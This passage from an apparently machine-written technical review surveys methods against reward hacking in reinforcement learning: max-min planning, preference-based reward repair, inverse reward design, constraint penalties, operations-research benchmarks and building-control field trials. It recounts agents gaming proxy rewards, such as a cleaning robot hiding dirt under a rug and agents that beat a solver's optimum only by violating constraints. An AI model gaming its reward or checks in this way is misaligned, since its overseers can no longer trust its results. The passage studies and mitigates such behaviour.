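A proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a divergence of at least 1, so the top row is the best case. Both formulas equal zero when $G = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so the tighter bound doesn't certify any policy that the other misses. But it changes which of the certified policies the agent prefers, because it penalises only the part of the movement that the proxy gain doesn't explain.

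Liu and colleagues compared the two methods in the same simulators. Part of their results table is below. True rewards are in each simulator's own units, and worst cases are in standard deviations above or below the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy, true reward | ORPO, true reward | Max-min, true reward | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
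| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |

The traffic scores aren't comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose base policy scored −2,280. Neither max-min nor ORPO is clearly better on the true reward. Max-min did worse than ORPO in traffic and slightly better in glucose. In the pandemic task, max-min scored above the base policy and ORPO scored below it.

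Max-min has a far better worst case, but it is still below the base policy in every environment. An agent that copied the base policy would have $G = 0$ and $\chi^2 = 0$, so its worst case would be exactly zero, and a perfect optimiser of this objective could never do worse. The trained agents did do worse, so the fault must lie in the training or in the estimated occupancy ratios. An operator can't rely on the theoretical guarantee unless the agent's estimated worst case is above zero.

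Estimating those ratios is hard. The original ORPO updated its discriminator only a few times each round. The resulting traffic policy spent 0.038% of its time in state-action pairs that the base policy never visited, where the opponent can set the reward arbitrarily low. More thorough discriminator training cut this to 0.018%, and the max-min agents avoided such pairs entirely.

### Choosing the correlation

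Both methods need a value for $r$, which depends on the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained max-min agents with nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. In traffic, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy with a higher true reward than the base policy. In the pandemic and glucose environments, only values of 0.7 and above did. They chose the value with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward, and the resulting policies improved on the base policy in all three environments. This is encouraging, but a higher $r$ also admits fewer rewards, which tends to make a good worst-case return easier to achieve.

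They also suggest estimating $r$ from a sample. An expert would score some of the states and actions in the base policy's records, and the operator would compute the correlation between these scores and the proxy. With 100 independent scores and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. At the lower end, the policy with a divergence of 2.25 has no guaranteed gain. A thousand scores would narrow the interval to between 0.78 and 0.82 and leave a guaranteed gain of about 0.07. Neighbouring minutes of a microgrid's log are nearly identical, so to give independent scores an expert would have to score moments spread over many days.

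### Using the worst case as a diagnosis

The set of rewards with a given correlation includes absurd ones, such as a reward that depends heavily on one particular battery level. Liu and colleagues' linear version restricts the set to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This makes the worst-case reward more realistic, and the weights in that reward show an engineer where the policy is vulnerable.

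In the traffic environment, the proxy gives headway, the gap between vehicles, a tenth of the weight it gives speed. The worst reward for the max-min agent put almost all its weight on headway. An engineer who saw this would check whether headway matters more than its weight in the proxy reflects. In the pandemic environment, the worst reward for the ORPO agent put a large weight on political cost, which the proxy leaves out. For the max-min agent, that weight was zero because its policy incurred no political cost.

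The political cost appeared only when the researchers included it in the list of features, so the diagnosis can't reveal an outcome that nobody listed. The linear version's guarantee has the same limit. Its worst-case result was better than the base policy's by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic when the rewards were built from the proxy's own features. With rewards built from the true reward's features, the worst case fell to 0.12 and 0.17 standard deviations below the base policy's result.

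### Repairing the reward from preferences

Both methods so far keep the proxy as it is. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction $h$ and adds it to the proxy:

$$\hat R(s,a,s') = \tilde R(s,a,s') + h(s,a,s').$$

The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
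2. Pair runs of this policy with runs of the base policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

Comparing the agent's runs with a run of ordinary driving shows what is wrong with them. An agent that blocks the ramp produces only runs with a blocked ramp, so comparing those with one another reveals little about what good traffic looks like.

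PBRR assumes that people usually, but not always, prefer the run with the higher true return. If one run's return is higher by $D$, the assumed probability that a person prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-D})$, which is 73% for $D = 1$ and 95% for $D = 3$. The standard way to learn a reward from preferences is to choose the one that makes the observed preferences most probable.

Requiring only that a correction match the operator's ranking leaves too much freedom. In the earlier ranking of four days, day A burned 900 litres of fuel with no shortage, while day D burned 600 litres and left 100 kWh unserved. A reward that counts only fuel ranks D higher by 300, but the operator prefers A. Adding more than 300 to day A or subtracting more than 300 from day D would match that preference equally well. But a bonus for day A would also reward whatever else the plant was doing that day, including running a generator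 it didn't need, and the agent would learn to copy the waste.

PBRR therefore adds two terms to the standard loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + w_1\, \underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\big[h(\tau_1)^2 + h(\tau_2)^2\big] + w_2\, \underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\big[h(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $h(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The first term makes the repaired reward fit the preferences. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranks correctly. For pairs the proxy ranks wrongly, the third discourages changes to the preferred run, so the correction falls mainly on the less preferred one. The last two terms assume that the proxy gives bad behaviour too much reward, which the paper considers the usual cause of reward hacking. Their weights shrink over the rounds, so later preferences can override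 this assumption where it is wrong.

The paper tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and a small tomato-watering world, with three training runs for each method. The alternatives included agents that learned a reward entirely from preferences, learned a correction with the standard loss, or were penalised for straying from the base policy. After the first round of preferences, no other method significantly outperformed PBRR in any environment. In every environment except traffic, PBRR significantly beat each alternative in at least one round. It also needed far fewer preferences to reach good performance, and its final policies beat the base policy in every environment.

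Stability may matter as much to an operator. Several of the other methods improved and then got worse as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward could produce a very different policy. Without the true reward, nobody could have known which round to stop at. PBRR was much steadier, except in the glucose environment, and removing its two extra terms made it less stable and less effective in all four environments.

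In these experiments, a program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward, using the same formula that the learning algorithm assumes. Its mistakes were therefore the kind the algorithm expects, although the researchers also tested noisier answers. They explain that collecting enough preferences from experts would have been prohibitively expensive, which is at odds with the method's aim of making feedback affordable.

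The questions would also be hard for a real expert. Each one compares two complete runs, and in the glucose simulator a run covers 20 days of insulin doses. Shorter clips would be easier to judge, but the paper avoids them because simulated preferences based on a clip's total reward poorly match how people choose. In the microgrid, for instance, an operator might prefer an hour that burns more fuel because it leaves the battery fuller. Before relying on PBRR, a utility would need to test whether its staff can rank a few dozen runs consistently.

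A repaired reward can still be hacked. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the final glucose reward, the true reward eventually fell. The repair had covered the behaviour agents reached during the preference rounds, and further optimisation took them beyond it. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, performance stayed the same or improved with longer training.

The paper also proves that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the base policy. The proof requires error-free preferences, comparisons between all the runs that the two policies can produce, and a perfect optimiser. The experiments met none of these conditions, so the theorem explains why the method could work but doesn't guarantee that the policies it produced were at least as good as the base policy.

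### Inferring what the designer left unsaid

A reward can carry information about its author's wishes beyond what it states. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this idea in 2017 for *inverse reward design*, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(R \mid \tilde R) \ \propto\ P(\tilde R \mid R)\,P(R).$$

The method assumes that a designer whose true reward is $R$ is likely to write $\tilde R$ if an agent trained on $\tilde R$ scores well under $R$ in the environment the designer had in mind.

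An engineer might test a fuel-only reward in a simulator whose battery is so large that no policy ever runs short. The true reward might have no penalty for shortages, or it might penalize them at 876 litres of fuel per kilowatt-hour. Either would lead the engineer to write the same fuel-only reward for this simulator, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, they still are. An agent sent to a village with a small battery should therefore not conclude that shortages carry no penalty. If it averages over the two possibilities, it penalizes a 100 kWh blackout by 43,800 litres. A more cautious agent would plan for the higher penalty.

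The reasoning is unreliable if the proxy fails in the environment where the designer tested it. If the simulator had allowed shortages, inverse reward design would treat the fuel-only reward as evidence that shortages don't matter, because an engineer who cared about them would presumably have noticed the blackouts and changed the reward. But the engineer may have made a mistake. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that the method assumes a reward that already produces near-optimal behaviour, and none of the paper's four test environments has such a reward. Inverse reward design is better suited to a reward that worked in one environment and is about to be used in another.

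Past behaviour can also reveal limits that nobody wrote down. *Inverse constrained learning* uses a known reward and records of skilled operation to find rewarding behaviour that the operators consistently avoid. Suppose operators who only minimised fuel costs would switch both generators off on half of all windy nights. If the logs cover 20 windy nights and the real operators never did this, the chance of this being luck is about one in a million, so something other than fuel must have stopped them.

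The logs don't show why the staff always kept at least one generator on. The staff may have a rule against turning both off, which could apply at all times, only when one person is on duty, or only when the battery is below some level. All of these versions fit the records if the relevant conditions never varied. Keeping one on may also be just a habit. An algorithm that learned from the industrial rule would conclude that one generator must always stay on, and so would forbid turning both off even when the battery can cover the gap, which the shield described earlier allows. An inferred constraint is therefore most useful as a question for the operator, who can say whether it protects anything.

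### Penalising a known exploit

Once the operator knows how an agent exploits its reward, the obvious fix is to forbid or penalise that behaviour. Roy and colleagues argue that constraints could save much of the work of specifying rewards, and an exploit that a sensor can detect is a natural candidate for a constraint.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* studies a case in which the misspecified reward can be corrected exactly. A robot moves around a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry patches to the bin one at a time or hide dirt under a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt raises it as much as removing dirt does. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

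The cost is 1 each time the robot covers dirt, plus 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Over any episode,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

The proof counts the patches that disappear from the sensor's view. Each one adds 1 to the proxy reward, and the robot has either delivered it, covered it or kept hold of it. Delivering a patch adds 1 to the true reward, while covering or keeping it adds 1 to the cost. The cost therefore equals the proxy reward minus the true reward.

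The paper trained the agent with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. Ignoring discounting and shaping, the identity turns this reward into

$$\text{proxy gain} - 2 \times \text{cost} = \text{true reward} - \text{cost}.$$

With a penalty of 1, the penalized reward would have equaled the true reward. The paper stresses that the agent never receives the true reward, but anyone who can measure this cost can subtract it from the misspecified reward to get the true one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a designer knows and can detect every way the agent can cheat.

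The rise in true reward from 0 to 2 mentioned earlier is a count of deliveries. The agent trained only on the proxy covered two patches and delivered none, while the penalised agent covered none and delivered two of the four. Since the penalised agent covered nothing, its cost of 1 means that it ended the episode still carrying dirt, although the paper describes its policy as free of abandoned dirt. The scores are also slightly inconsistent, because the paper gives both agents a final sensor reading of 23 even though their proxy gains from the same starting grid were 2 and 3.

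It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes and the other for 500. The fix also included 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. The settings listed for both agents don't specify that the baseline trained without these demonstrations. If it did, the comparison tests the penalty and the demonstrations together. In an earlier version of the experiment, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward then fell back towards the baseline's. This suggests that the penalty could stop the cheating but that the agent needed examples to learn to clean honestly.

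The comparison used one fixed layout and one agent of each kind. A fair test would use many layouts and give both agents the same demonstrations and training time.

The paper also derives a stronger guarantee for a hard limit. If the episode ends or the action is blocked once the cost reaches $K$, the true reward is at least the proxy gain minus $K$ in every episode, not just on average. The paper's experiments don't include an agent trained this way. A mask on the "cover" action would mostly enforce this limit, but no mask can prevent the robot from running out of time while holding dirt.

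The identity holds only if the robot has no other way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also block the sensor's view, the proxy would rise while the true reward and the cost stayed the same, so the penalty would not discourage this new exploit. This is the simplest form of Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier objection to constraints.

### What each method assumes

| Method | What the operator has to supply | When it fails |
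|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from the base policy | A decent base policy and a penalty weight | The best behaviour is far from the base policy |
| Max-min planning | A base policy, a correlation and, in the linear version, a list of features | The correlation is badly wrong or a feature is missing |
| Preference-based repair | Someone who can rank whole runs, and a policy for contrast | People can't judge the runs, or training goes beyond them |
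| Inverse reward design | The environment in which the designer tested the reward | The reward already failed there |
| Inverse constrained learning | A known reward and records of skilled operation | Habits look like rules |
| Penalty on a known exploit | A signal that detects the exploit | The agent finds another one |

A distance penalty is the easiest of these to start with for a utility that already runs a microgrid, because it has years of records from its base policy. The
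penalty requires no work from the staff, and if it is too heavy, the village keeps something close to its present service. But the agent can't achieve savings that require very different behaviour.

Preference-based repair depends less on the quality of the base policy. In the practical simulators, PBRR's base policies were learned by imitation, two of them from only a handful of demonstrations. In further tests, PBRR matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialised base policy. A bad base policy can still provide a useful contrast, whereas penalising the agent for departing from it holds the agent back. A new village with no operating history might therefore do better to ask an experienced engineer to compare simulated days.

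Learning a reward correction while also penalising distance from the base policy doesn't necessarily help. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested this combination and found that, even with PBRR's own loss, it used preferences less efficiently than PBRR in every environment except traffic. When the base policy is weak, the penalty can keep the agent from acting on a reward that has already been repaired.

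## How well do constrained agents meet operational goals in practice?

Most experiments so far used grid worlds, simulated robots or simulators chosen to show a particular fault. An operator also needs to know how constrained agents perform on the scheduling and control problems that companies already solve in other ways. Two benchmarks from 2025 test this in simulation, and a few field trials have tested learned controllers in real buildings.

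### Planning problems with a known best answer

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like production schedules and supply chains. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) turns nine operations research problems into CMDPs. In the generator-scheduling task, for example, the agent decides every hour which of five generators to run and how much power each produces. The reward is minus the operating cost, which includes a charge for unmet demand. A separate cost penalises changing a generator's output too fast or switching it on or off too soon.

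The main results cover eight tasks and five algorithms: CPO, two Lagrangian methods (TRPOLag and DDPGLag), a penalty method called P3O, and OnCRPO, which improves the reward while the agent is within budget and reduces the cost when it isn't. The test cases are deterministic, so the commercial solver Gurobi can compute the best plan that violates no constraints. The table compares this optimum with the agent that best combined a high return with few violations.

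| Task | Optimal return | Best agent's return | Shortfall | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power system | −267.7 | −298 | 11% | 0 |
| Managing supply-chain stock | 11,266 | 7,599 | 33% | 0 |
| Running and maintaining compressors | −1,222 | −1,273 | 4% | 19.9 |
| Scheduling generators | −197,258 | −218,334 | 11% | 9.2 |
| Operating batteries on a grid | −54,173 | −90,266 | 67% | 0.02 |
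| Blending liquids to a specification | 1,800 | 0.03 | 100% | 190 |
| Scheduling a chemical plant, version 1 | 364 | −12 | Over 100% | 71 |
| Scheduling a chemical plant, version 2 | 364 | −11 | Over 100% | 71 |

The researchers call a result reasonable if the return is within 35% of the optimum and violations are few. Agents met that standard on the first four tasks, but an agent did so without any violations on only the first two. On the compressor task, every agent violated some constraints. On generator scheduling, P3O violated none, but its plan cost 2.8 times as much as the optimal one.

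All five algorithms failed at the blending task and at both versions of the chemical plant task, although these problems are small. The blending task, for example, has two inputs, four blenders, two products and six time periods. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that whole-number decisions and irregular sets of permitted actions make steady improvement difficult.

Two agents had returns above the solver's optimum. On the power-system task, DDPGLag had a return of −19 but a violation cost of 689,140. On the compressor task, P3O had a return of −1,188 and a violation cost of 752. No plan that satisfies the constraints can beat the solver's, so an agent with a higher return must have violated a constraint. An operator who can solve a simplified version of a problem exactly could use this comparison as a quick test for reward hacking.

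On four of the tasks, P3O's test results also differed greatly from its results in the last round of training, so an operator who watched only the training curves would have misjudged its performance.

The comparison favours the solver, which needs an exact model and is given all future demand in advance. A learned agent might compare better with the solver when demand is uncertain, but the experiments didn't test that. Still, an agent that can't find a legal blending plan when everything is predictable is unlikely to find one under uncertainty.

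### Keeping a power grid running

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators in France, Britain and Germany to build *RL2Grid*, a set of 39 tasks on seven simulated grids with 14 to 118 substations. The agent must keep a grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, while lines go out of service for maintenance and, on some grids, fail at random. In 32 of the tasks, it changes how lines and equipment connect inside substations, which costs almost nothing. In the other seven, it changes the output of power stations, which can be expensive. The reward combines how long the grid survives, the spare capacity on its lines and the cost of the agent's actions.

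The main difficulty is the number of possible layouts. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 55, and some substations in larger grids have more than 65,000. No existing method can find the best layout for a realistic grid, so the agents can't be compared with an optimum. Human operators rely on layouts that have worked before.

The benchmark includes two rules based on operators' practice. Under the *idle* rule, the agent acts only when at least one line reaches 95% of its capacity. The *recovery* rule is the same, except that it also restores the grid's original layout during quiet periods, one substation at a time. The table shows the average share of the month that the grid survived, for the best of three algorithms on the easiest version of each task, where the agent can choose from only 50 actions.

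| Grid | Best agent alone | Best agent with a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, with random failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, with random failures and batteries | 7% | 28% |

On the smallest grid, the idle rule raised the survival rate of one algorithm, DQN, from 7% to 86%. The rules probably help for the same reason as the microgrid's shield, since they make the routine decisions and leave the agent fewer chances to make harmful ones. Even with the rules, the best agents kept the larger grids running for only about eight days.

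The discount factor may be part of the problem. The researchers tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 and chose 0.9, presumably because it gave the best training results. With five-minute steps, a blackout an hour away then counts 28% as much as an immediate one, and a blackout six hours away counts 0.05% as much. The agents were therefore optimising little beyond the next hour or two, although the test lasted a month.

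Marchesini and colleagues also wrote two safety constraints. One forbids unmet demand and splitting the grid into disconnected parts. The other limits how often lines overload or disconnect to avoid damage. They tested a Lagrangian version of the PPO algorithm with each constraint on the smallest grid. The constrained agents failed to control the grid and overloaded the lines more severely than the unconstrained agents did. The researchers suspect that the constraints made the problem harder to optimise.

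A budget of zero could also contribute, because costs are never negative and the ordinary update described earlier can then raise the multiplier but never lower it. Any month that ends early in a blackout raises it further, even if the agent is improving. The paper is inconsistent about which constraint had this budget. It is unmet demand in the main text, but the appendix lists a budget of zero for overloads and 50 for unmet demand. The main text is probably right, because an episode ends at the first loss of supply, so the cost for unmet demand could never reach 50.

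This result shows that adding a constraint to a working agent can worsen both its performance and its safety. It comes from one constrained algorithm on one grid, so it doesn't show that constraints are the wrong approach for power systems.

### Cooling an office when electricity prices change

Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, studied a simulated office of about 100 square metres. Every 15 minutes, the agent chooses a target temperature. It has to keep the office between 21.5°C and 23.5°C during working hours and between 20.5°C and 24.5°C otherwise. Electricity costs $0.222 per kilowatt-hour between noon and 6 p.m. and $0.077 the rest of the day, so the cheapest approach is to cool the building before noon and let it warm up slowly in the afternoon.

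They trained CPO with neural networks and with linear functions, which take weighted sums of the observations. They compared both with PPO, which received a penalty for discomfort, and with *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, MPC uses a model of the building to plan the next 24 hours, then carries out only the first step of the plan. Here the model was identical to the simulator, so MPC's results are the best that planning 24 hours ahead can achieve.

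| Controller | Energy (kWh) | Saving on the bill | Violations (°C-steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, minimising energy | 184 | Baseline | 0 |
| MPC, minimising the bill | 193 | 22.5% | 0 |
| PPO, discomfort penalty of 0.1 | 190 | 25.9% | 121 |
| PPO, discomfort penalty of 1 | 205 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
| CPO, neural networks | 220 | 12.3% | 4.2 |
| CPO, linear functions | 240 | 16.1% | 1.3 |

A °C-step is one degree outside the limits for 15 minutes, so the linear agents' total for the month equals one degree outside the limits for about 20 minutes. The linear version saved nearly 4 percentage points more than the neural-network version and had 69% fewer violations, although the paper reports 75%. The CPO results are averages over ten training runs. With neural networks, a good run saved 20% and a poor one 11%.

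The linear agents may have had an advantage because the simulated building is itself a linear model. They might do less well in a real building with less regular behaviour.

Both versions of CPO used a lot of energy. The linear version cut the bill by 16% but used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimising baseline and 25% more than the MPC that minimised the bill. That is fine for an owner who only wants a smaller bill, but not for one who also has an energy target. The constraint covered only temperature, and the reward counted energy at its price, so saving energy earned less reward when electricity was cheap.

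Training became unstable as the budget for violations approached zero, but a small budget of 0.1 worked. The agent also needed more than ten months of data to learn a reasonable policy. That is feasible in a simulator, but few tenants would accept ten months of trial and error.

### Does learning beat model predictive control?

The MPC and PPO controllers in the office study differed both in algorithm and in how they handled comfort, which was a constraint for MPC and a penalty for PPO. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a Brussels house with a heat pump and ran an MPC and two learning algorithms, each at 12 penalty weights and in a constrained version.

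At the largest weight, the three methods' energy use differed by at most 2%. Replacing the penalty with a constraint raised energy use by 7% to 33% and reduced violations of the comfort limits. The choice of weight mattered most between about 0.05 and 0.4. At higher weights, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort rose about a hundredfold. An operator choosing a controller for such a house should therefore spend more time on the comfort limits than on the algorithm.

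The constraint in this study was in effect a very large penalty. The house has no cooling and can start a test outside its limits, so no controller can always meet them. With a budget of zero, the multiplier would have kept growing, so the researchers capped it at 100. The constrained MPC used a fixed weight of 1,000.

The methods needed very different amounts of data. The researchers fitted the MPC's model to two weeks of the house's operation. Each learning agent trained on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years, which was possible only because the researchers had a fast simulator of the house. But the MPC received exact weather forecasts, which wouldn't be available in a real house.

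Earlier comparisons of reinforcement learning and MPC differ on which is better. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a study of home energy use in which a learned policy achieved 62% of MPC's cost saving. In another, over a simulated year, learning saved 7.1% of energy and three kinds of MPC saved 7.2% to 8.4%. But on energy systems with imperfect forecasts, learning beat an MPC with a linear model. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that MPC's advantage depends on how accurate its model and forecasts are. Each of these studies handled comfort in only one way for each method, which may explain some of the differences.

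Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports a similar pattern outside engineering. In his simulations, exact dynamic programming, which computes the best policy from a known model, generally matched or beat learning wherever it was feasible to run. Learning is therefore most useful when there is no good model or the problem is too large to solve exactly. Choosing power grid layouts is too large a problem to solve exactly, but the results in *RL2Grid* show that learning can also fail on such problems.

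### Trials in real buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented field trials. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used a learned controller to manage the chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The goal was to use less energy while keeping people comfortable, and the reward was minus the plant's energy use in each five-minute step.

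The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements, such as temperatures. At each step, it sampled 100,000 actions that met the action limits, and an ensemble of neural networks predicted the energy use and future measurements for each one. The agent discarded any action that might break a measurement limit on a cautious reading of these predictions, then usually chose the remaining action with the best energy score. The building's management system checked every action for safety and could change it or return control to the usual rule-based controller.

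The learned controller and the existing one ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller. Trane's engineers had improved the existing controller before the trial, so the savings may be larger at a typical plant.

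The savings were smaller in hot weather and when demand was high. Luo and colleagues explain that the equipment was running near capacity at those times, so the agent had few choices. A learned controller will probably save less in a plant that always runs near its limits.

The trial also shows how hard it is to write down limits. Facility managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they couldn't list all the rules in advance, and some combinations of their rules left no permitted action. Luo and colleagues also found it very hard to get managers to name penalties for breaking a limit, which supports the earlier argument that thresholds are easier to state than weights.

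Old records were less useful than expected because the rule-based controller had nearly always made the same choices. Networks trained on its data learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand, without using the agent's actions. The networks were therefore useless for choosing actions, even though their prediction errors looked small. The team discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what an engineer would expect.

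*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) summarises the second trial, by Silvestri and colleagues. Their agent had to keep rooms at the right temperature in a building that heats and cools them through its own structure. They trained it on a simplified model fitted to measurements. In simulation, it controlled temperature as well as an ideal MPC but used 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. These results are compatible because the simulation compared the agent with an ideal controller, while the real trial compared it with rule-based ones.

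Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested a learning agent and a model predictive controller (MPC) for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. The goal was to keep the temperature close to target while reducing total and peak energy use. The learning agent inferred the weights for these aims from past operation, with little guidance from the user, whereas engineers tuned the MPC's weights by hand. Both controllers changed only the thermostat's setting, so the thermostat still controlled the heat pump.

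| | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, compared with a constant setting | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4% to 30.9% | 2.6% to 38.3% |
| Reports of discomfort | None noted | 3 |
| Estimated work for another house | 9 days | 6 days |

The intervals are far too wide to show which method saves more. The learning agent also kept the house cooler, especially in its first days, and a cooler house needs less heating under any controller, so part of its saving may have come from providing less comfort. A fair test would compare the two controllers at the same level of comfort, as Liebeskind and colleagues could in simulation.

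Learning's clearest advantage was that it took less labour. Installing and commissioning the equipment took about four days for either method, but the control work took about five more days for MPC and about two for learning. These are the researchers' own estimates for the versions they used.

In a reported comparison in a commercial test building, a form of MPC saved just over 50% and learning saved 48%. Many of the failures there came from communication errors between computers, not from the controllers.

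### What the successful trials have in common

In all three trials, ordinary instruments such as energy meters and thermometers could show within days whether the controllers were meeting their goals. The sepsis system could not be tested this way because nobody could observe how the same patients would have done under different doses.

The agents also had limited jobs. In the two trials whose controls the papers describe, the agent mostly adjusted settings for equipment that already had its own controller. Its worst decisions could still waste energy or make people cold, but other systems kept running the machinery. By contrast, the agents in *SafeOR-Gym* had to produce a complete plan for a plant, and many of their plans violated constraints.

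Small violations were also tolerable. Luo and colleagues allowed some breaches of their limits on measurements, and an uncomfortable room can return to normal within hours. An agent can therefore make mistakes and learn from them, but it has much less freedom to do so on a power grid that must never lose supply.

A good simulator seems to help but wasn't essential. Rawat says that needing an accurate simulator is one of the main limits on reinforcement learning's successes, and Silvestri and colleagues trained their agent on a model of their building. But Luo and colleagues and Mulayim and colleagues had no simulator. Both teams started with records of past building operation, and their agents continued to learn while in control. Their first attempts also needed a lot of changes. Mulayim and colleagues' original method didn't work, and they had to modify it before they could run the trial.

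These similarities can't show which features caused the success, because we don't know how often projects with the same features failed, and failed projects rarely become papers. All three trials also dealt with indoor climate, so they provide little evidence about warehouses, hospitals or power grids.

### How much do published successes prove?

There are few field trials to judge from. *From Data to Valves* (2026) contrasts a decade of simulation results for heating and cooling with a few real deployments. Mulayim and colleagues found only four published trials of reinforcement learning in homes, which lasted 43 days in total. One of these measured its savings against a simulated baseline instead of a real one.

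Selective publication can greatly exaggerate the savings when trials are this short. Suppose learned controllers save 5% of a house's energy, and each month-long trial is as imprecise as the learning agent's month in Indiana, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A measured saving would then have to reach nearly 18% to be statistically significant. About one trial in 13 would reach that level by luck, and the average measured saving in those trials would be 22%. If only those trials were published, the published average would be more than four times the true saving.

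This doesn't mean any particular result is wrong. Luo and colleagues' figures are less open to the problem because their trials lasted three months and switched controllers daily, which averages out much of the weather's effect. The *SafeOR-Gym* and *RL2Grid* benchmarks also help correct the overall impression by reporting every algorithm's failures alongside its successes.

An operator can run the same alternate-day test on their own plant instead of relying on published savings. The test works well for cooling because most effects of one controller fade within a few hours of a handover. It would work less well for the microgrid, where one controller could drain the battery and cause a shortage during the other's turn. By the earlier $3/n$ rule, three months without a blackout would also be far too short to rule out rare ones.
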